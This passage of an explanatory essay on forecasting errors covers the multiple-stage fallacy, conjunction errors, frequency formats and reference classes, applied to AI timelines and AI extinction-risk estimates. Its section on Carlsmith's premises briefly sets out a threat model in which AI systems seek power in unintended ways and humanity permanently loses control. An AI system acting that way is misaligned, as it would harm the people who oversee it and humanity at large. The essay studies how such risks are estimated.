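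People also overlook other routes to the outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 100%. Suppose a forecast has ten steps, each 98% likely given the earlier ones. The chance of all ten is then 82%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 90% will get 35%, and if she splits the steps further and still gives each one 90%, she can make the answer as low as she likes. For Trump's last two stages, the markets' 74% implied about 90% for one and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky points out how overconfident those figures would have sounded without a market.

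According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, arguments that multiply the probabilities of many steps to get a tiny number may be especially persuasive to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy. These people have learned that long stories are improbable, so the tiny number looks to them like the result of careful reasoning.

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post disliked the word "fallacy", because it suggests that splitting a forecast into stages is itself a mistake. They have a point, since the chain rule is exact and the answer can be wrong only if the inputs are wrong or some of the steps aren't necessary. One commenter quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. To show that a particular estimate is too low, a critic has to say which step is wrong and why.

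### Transformative AI by 2043

Critics have made the charge against a 2023 estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, which the post on question decomposition lists as an example of the method. They estimated ten factors to work out how likely it was that AI would be able to do nearly all human work, at human cost or less, by 2043.

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
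| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't prevent it | 90% |
| Wars don't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
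| Severe depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

The first five multiply to about 1% and all ten to 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that each estimate assumed success at the earlier steps, and that some would have been far lower otherwise. Critics doubted that the estimates were conditional. If researchers had algorithms that could do nearly all human work, they could use them to improve software and chips, which should make a cost below $25 an hour much more likely than 16%. Another reader replied that the two forecasters might just disagree with their critics about how likely each step was, and the numbers alone don't show which explanation is right.

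The critics were more convincing about particular connections between steps. The estimate for wars depended heavily on a conflict over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But if chip production had already grown massively, Taiwan would probably matter less. One of the two forecasters called this a great criticism and agreed that they might have relied too much on where chips are made today.

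Another objection was that some of the steps weren't necessary. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and more intelligent AI can work with worse robots. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average. If the quantities are independent and normally distributed, all five will be above average only one time in 32, but their sum will be above average half the time. Using conditional probabilities doesn't solve this problem, because even accurate ones only give the chance that every step happens, not the chance of the outcome.

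The estimate also included five things that could delay AI and none that could unexpectedly speed it up. A critic suggested three that could: an international race, an economic boom that pours money into AI, and an early, expensive AI that makes key scientific discoveries. If each had a 5% chance of putting AI back on track, the overall probability would be about 14%, more than 30 times the original figure. At 1% each, it would still be about 3%. The forecaster who replied agreed that including such events would be very reasonable and would give much higher numbers. The 5% figures were only illustrative, though, and an economic boom might not be enough if the world were decades behind schedule.

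Three of the ten inputs look out of date as of late 2026. The 60% for algorithms now seems too low, since AI has solved a major open problem in mathematics and is speeding up AI research. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the second step only 40% partly because AI that arrived in the late 2030s would have few years left to learn physical jobs from experience. If AI arrives around 2030, that reason mostly disappears. They based the 16% for running costs partly on their estimate of how much computing the brain does, and AI's success at difficult intellectual work makes this comparison less convincing.

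Raising these three estimates to, say, 90%, 90% and 70% brings the final answer to about 6%. Even if all three were certain, the answer would be only about 10%, which is the product of the other seven factors. The disagreement therefore now depends mostly on robots, chips and disruptions, and on whether AI would help to overcome them. One of the forecasters said in 2023 that the biggest disagreement with a leading critic was over how quickly AI would improve itself. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, supports the critic.

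None of this proves the forecast wrong. It was about nearly all human work, including physical work, and there are still 17 years to go.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used the same method to estimate the risk of a catastrophe by 2070. He was then at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that makes grants. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

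1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use it.
3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that does but still looks attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage, perhaps more than $1 trillion.
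5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The result was about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

This doubling requires only a small change at each step. Six equal estimates multiply to 5% if each is about 61%, and to 10% if each is about 68%. A forecaster could double her answer without noticing that she had become slightly less doubtful about every step.

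Carlsmith's argument also leaves out some routes to disaster. If safe AI were only a little harder to build, the third premise would be false, but a catastrophe could still happen. He says he is examining one specific worry among many, so his 5% is not an estimate of the total risk from AI. He also warns that his numbers are rough and unstable, and includes an appendix on the problems of reasoning in several steps.

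His revision is weak evidence that such estimates tend to start too low. He is only one person, and progress in AI between 2021 and 2022 could also have been a good reason to raise the estimate.

### Which way an estimate is likely to err

A reader can test whether each step is necessary by imagining that it fails while everything else goes as described. If the outcome could still happen, multiplying the steps' probabilities gives too low an estimate for the core claim. The licensing law is necessary for one route to licences, but not for licences in general, because regulators might use their existing powers.

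Steps that are almost certain also tend to lower the final estimate, because cautious people give them 90% or 95% instead of 99%. Removing them is often better. Yudkowsky criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman's published estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. After publishing it, Kaufman removed the steps he thought very likely to succeed and greatly reduced the probability that something not on his list would go wrong.

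Marcus's figure for *AI 2027* was too low because he treated connected steps as independent. The same mistake makes an estimate too high when one step makes the next less likely. For example, a very serious AI accident might lead a government to ban the training of powerful models instead of introducing licences.

An estimate can also be too high because one step hides several others. For example, "The government takes control of AI" may require a legal power, a decision to use it, and companies that comply. If a forecaster gives such a step 80% but can't explain how it would happen, she should split it up before accepting the number.

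Listing alternative routes to an outcome can make the estimate too high, in the same way that listing stages can make it too low. Suppose an outcome could happen in ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance. The chance that at least one happens is just under 10%. Someone who feels that 1% is too confident and gives each route 10% will get 65%.

Finally, a reader can repeat the calculation with every step a little lower and then a little higher. In the licensing example, lowering all four final estimates by ten percentage points gives about 6.5% for the first route, and raising them by the same amount gives about 25%. If a policy makes sense at 25% but not at 6.5%, the reader needs better evidence about the steps before relying on the answer.

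## Restating a forecast in frequencies and checking it against past cases

A forecaster who splits a story into steps still has to judge how probable each step is. She can do this in a frequency format, asking "how many out of 100 cases?" instead of "how probable is it?", or she can look up how often similar things have happened.

### The health survey

Tversky and Kahneman tested four versions of their heart attack question on students with no statistical training. The students imagined a health survey of men of all ages in British Columbia. In the first version, they estimated what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Most made the conjunction error by giving the second group the higher percentage. The other versions changed the question only slightly.

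| What students estimated | Students | Made the conjunction error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, starting with all men over 55 before the combination | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, with all men over 55 before the combination | 360 | 11% |

These small changes have large effects. By comparison, more than half of students still made the error in the Linda problem when they had to bet, or when the plain statement included the words "whether or not".

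Students who made the error might have misread the second question as asking what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman put that question to 55 other students, whose average answer was 59%. Those who had made the error in the first version averaged 45%, so they weren't simply answering the wrong question, though the higher percentage may have influenced their answers.

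Tversky and Kahneman thought numbers help because people picture the men as a group. Someone who imagines 100 men, 12 of whom have had heart attacks, can see that at most 12 have had one and are also over 55. Estimating the number of men over 55 first probably helps in a similar way, by making people think of two overlapping groups.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the wording mattered more, because "frequency" is less ambiguous than "probability". When 20 students explained "frequency" to an imaginary non-native speaker, only one of their 55 paraphrases was non-mathematical, and none of the students made the conjunction error. Hertwig and Gigerenzer then compared the two explanations using four versions of the Linda problem, each answered by about 24 students.

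| Version | Made the error |
|---|---|
| 200 women fit the description: how many are bank tellers? | 13% |
| Linda fits the description: how many of 200 women like her are bank tellers? | 20% |
| The same, without saying how many women there are | 16% |
| Chance picks Linda from 200 such women: how probable is it that she is a bank teller? | 67% |

Removing the clues about the group made little difference, but asking for a probability had a large effect. This supports Hertwig and Gigerenzer's view, although the last version also draws attention to one woman, and students may have forgotten the other 199.

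The health survey supports Tversky and Kahneman. In its first version, people estimated percentages and the word "probable" never appeared, so that word's ambiguity can't explain why errors fell from 65% to 25%. Both explanations may be partly right.

### How far the remedy works

Early experiments found that people made far fewer errors with frequencies than with probabilities. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that in a 1988 experiment by Fiedler, the average error rate across seven problems was 73% with probabilities and 23% with frequencies. But Fiedler's participants ranked the statements in the probability version and gave numbers in the frequency version. People make fewer errors when they give numbers of any kind than when they rank statements, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimate that this accounts for almost half of the usual difference in error rates between the two versions of the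 Linda problem.

In *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008) therefore mentioned "100 women who are like Linda" in every version and changed only the kind of answer they asked for. The table shows how many students made the error in the first two experiments.

| Kind of answer | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by probability | 88% | 82% |
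| Probability from 0% to 100% | 56% | 71% |
| Number out of 100 | 57% | 33% |

Frequencies did no better than numerical probabilities in the first experiment, but much better in the second. In the second, students filled in both blanks in "__ out of __", which may have made them think harder about the group. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 students, so chance could also explain part of the difference. After five experiments, Neace and colleagues concluded that either format can reduce errors, and that frequencies help only if the question mentions a definite group.

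In *Frequency illusions and other fallacies* (2003), Sloman, Over and colleagues made the relation between the groups harder to see. According to Neace and colleagues, Sloman's team put seven other statements between the separate categories and the combination, and found no significant difference between frequencies and probabilities.

They also used a problem about a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 50 of every 1,000 healthy people. If 1,000 people take it, about 51 test positive and only one of them is ill, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of having the disease. More people solved this with frequencies than with probabilities alone. But a third version, which gave probabilities and made the groups clear, worked about as well as frequencies. The benefit seems to come from seeing how the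 groups fit together, and counting is one way to see this.

### Two opponents run an experiment together

In the Linda and health survey experiments above, each person judged both the plain category and the combination. Kahneman and Tversky had found that the error returned when one group estimated how many women were "bank tellers" and another estimated how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". Hertwig suspected that people took the second phrase to mean everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist. In Munich, he asked groups of 30 students to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

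Hertwig and Kahneman then tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes three experiments. The most important wording was "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", in which "and" can hardly be read as "or". Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

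Each person estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to one of the critical categories. In the first experiment, they also estimated the number of high school teachers. In the second, they estimated nothing else about Linda. In the third, they ranked and estimated five other categories as well. The table shows the average estimates.

| Category | One other category | No other category | Five other categories |
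|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |

Kahneman's prediction was right in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second, which neither had expected. A similar problem about James, a rebellious artist's son, gave the same pattern in the last two experiments but no error in the first.

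Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that the extra categories made people compare, and that comparing made the error more likely, but they disagreed about why. Kahneman thought comparison encouraged people to judge by resemblance, while people who saw a single category read it more carefully. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but hardly changed the estimate for the combination, so an experimenter could make the error appear or disappear by choosing different categories. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes don't rely on resemblance.

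Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* The error appeared again for Linda but not for James, and the results didn't support the idea that people misread "and".

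People reading a scenario usually see only the detailed version, so asking them for a number out of 100 may not correct their estimate unless they also estimate how likely the outcome is without the details.

### Counting possible futures

A frequency question about a unique event has to use imagined cases. For example, of 100 futures consistent with what we know today, in how many does a government take control of a leading AI company before 2031?

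Suppose a reader answers 20. She then estimates that a foreign state steals a leading company's software in 30 of the 100 futures. The number with both a theft and a takeover can't be more than 20. If the story had made her think that both would happen in 25, she can now see that her estimates conflict.

This method assumes that the 100 futures are a fair sample, in which more probable futures appear more often. If she fills the sample with the futures that are easiest to imagine, a vivid scenario will take up too many places. She can't solve this by listing different futures and counting each one once, because she could turn one future with a theft into five just by naming five possible thieves. To build a fair sample, she first has to judge how probable each kind of future is. The method can therefore make her estimates consistent with one another, but not accurate.

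In the experiments, people estimated numbers of men or women, who are much easier to picture as a group than possible futures, so the effect could be smaller for a forecast about AI.

### Percentages and odds

A sample of 100 futures is also too small to represent an event with a chance of one in a million. The smallest answer above zero is one in 100, and whole percentages have the same limit. The choice of scale can affect estimates much more than any of the changes to the health survey did.

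The 2023 study led by Ezra Karger for the Forecasting Research Institute included a survey of 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing ten examples, including the chances that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), that lightning kills a person (1 in 300,000) and that a newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million).

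| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

For extinction from any cause, the first estimate is 750,000 times the second. The lower figure may not be the public's real opinion, because the examples included some extremely rare events, which may have pulled the answers down. Percentages may have pulled answers up, because people mostly see them used for fairly likely things, such as a candidate's chance of winning an election. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might write 1% on one scale and "1 in 10 million" on the other, without having a definite number in mind.

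The follow-up both changed the scale and added examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. To find out, researchers could give some people the same examples as percentages and others the "1 in X" scale with only common events, such as rolling a six.

Averaging the two answers doesn't help either. The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is about 2.5%, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000, and there is no good reason to prefer one to the other. Most of the graduates also had no special knowledge of the risks, so even a stable answer could have been far from the truth.

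The institute describes a more general difficulty in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the tournament for which it ran the survey. People usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their probability when asked to think about them. Just asking about extinction may therefore raise people's estimates.

Bouchard used the 750,000-fold difference as evidence that wording could also have distorted the institute's survey about AI in 2030. Connacher Murphy replied that the difference mainly reflected the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities. Murphy's reply is reasonable, because an estimate of 23% has much less room to change. But smaller effects could still matter, and Murphy said the institute was testing for them.

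A reader can check a very low estimate of the chance of extinction by comparing it with familiar chances. If she says 5%, she thinks extinction is more likely than rolling two sixes with a pair of dice (1 in 36). If she says 1 in 15 million, she thinks it is less likely than a particular American baby growing up to be president. If she finds both comparisons absurd, she has at least ruled out both numbers.

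### Looking at past cases

Checking a forecast against similar past cases is often called taking the outside view. It adds evidence from outside the story, which restating the forecast in frequencies can't do.

People tend to ignore such evidence when they have a description to go on. Kahneman and Tversky describe experiments in which people ranked a person's possible occupations or fields of study. People relied on how common each one was when they had no description of the person, but when they had one they relied on resemblance, even if the experimenters had told them such descriptions were poor guides. A detailed scenario may have the same effect, leading readers to consider how well the events fit together instead of how often such things happen.

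Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a serious AI accident would lead to a licensing law within two years. She can take the following steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases, such as serious accidents with other new technologies, before checking how they turned out.
2. Count all the cases, including those that led to nothing. Suppose 7 out of 20 led to a licensing law, or 35%.
3. Adjust for what is different this time. Suppose that a government had already promised regulation twice as often in the cases that led to a law as in the others, and has done so now. The odds rise from 7:13 to 14:13, or about 52%.
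4. Repeat the process with another reasonable class to see how much the answer changes.

In the third step, only unusual features should matter. If every past accident caused public anger, public anger this time is no reason to go above 35%, however vividly a scenario describes it.

The Good Judgment Project's probability training improved forecasts, which is some evidence that checking a forecast against past cases helps. But the training also taught forecasters to average estimates, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from using past cases.

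Seeing many cases doesn't guarantee good estimates. Kahneman and Tversky describe an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which people diagnosed 250 patients with one of two diseases and learned the correct diagnosis each time. One disease was three times as common as the other, but when people later estimated how often each occurred with a given symptom, they answered as if the two were equally common. So a written count is safer than an impression of what usually happens.

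### Choosing a class for advanced AI

The outside view works best when there are many similar cases, but nobody has ever built AI that is better than humans at everything. Someone who compares it with electricity will expect it to spread gradually over decades, while someone who compares it with the arrival of humans among other large animals will expect something much worse. Both are choosing a class of past cases by resemblance, which is also how people go wrong in the Linda problem.

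Even when people agree that something has never happened, they can disagree about how long it has had the chance to happen. If an event hasn't occurred in n years, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for estimating probabilities from few cases, gives the chance that it will occur in the next m years as

m ÷ (n + m + 1).

The table applies the rule to a worldwide catastrophe caused by a machine, over the ten years from the end of 2026.

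| Start of the count | Years without a catastrophe | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Early factory machines, around 1760 | 266 | 4% |
| The founding of AI as a field, in 1956 | 70 | 12% |
| The release of ChatGPT, in late 2022 | 4 | 67% |

None of these is a good forecast. The AI of 1960 couldn't have caused a catastrophe, so its safety record is weak evidence about today's systems, and four years is too short a period to support much of a conclusion. The rule also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which makes little sense when the technology is changing quickly.

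Relying on people who are good at using past cases doesn't fully solve the problem. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while experts gave 3%. Superforecasters earned their reputation on very different questions. Replying to criticism from Nassim Taleb and others, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that superforecasting research was meant to help intelligence analysts, so it used questions that events would soon settle, and that it was never meant for estimating the risk of extreme events. They see it as complementary to Taleb's approach, which is meant to warn of disasters even if that means many false alarms.

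Past cases are more useful for the ordinary parts of an AI scenario. *AI 2027* includes a theft of trade secrets, a government taking more control of a company, and large construction projects finishing on time. All have many precedents, and a reader can check how often each has happened without deciding what superhuman AI resembles.

### Which remedy corrects which error

The remedies correct different errors, so a reader may need more than one of them.

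| Remedy | What it corrects | Measured effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the added detail separately first | Conjunction errors | Errors fell from 65% to 31% | Draws more attention to the detail |
| Ask "how many out of 100?" | Conjunction errors, mainly when the same person judges both events | Errors fell from 65% to 25%, or to 11% with the remedy above | Leaves no room for chances between zero and 1% |
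| Ask for both a percentage and "1 in X" | Trust in an answer that depends on the scale | Median estimates of extinction differed by a factor of 750,000 | May leave the reader with no usable estimate |
| Break the forecast into steps | Doubtful steps that a smooth story hides | Much better estimates of most very large quantities, but hardly any evidence for probabilities | Gives too low an answer if some steps aren't necessary |
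| Explain a different outcome | The influence of the first story | Cancelled a shift of about two points on a 13-point scale | Can make too many futures seem likely |
| List the alternatives in equal detail | Neglect of outcomes that the question doesn't name | Doctors' estimate for diagnoses missing from a short list rose from 50% to 69% | Can push estimates towards an equal split |
| Compare with past cases | Neglect of how common an outcome is | Formed part of a training course that improved accuracy | Can hide a danger that has no precedent |
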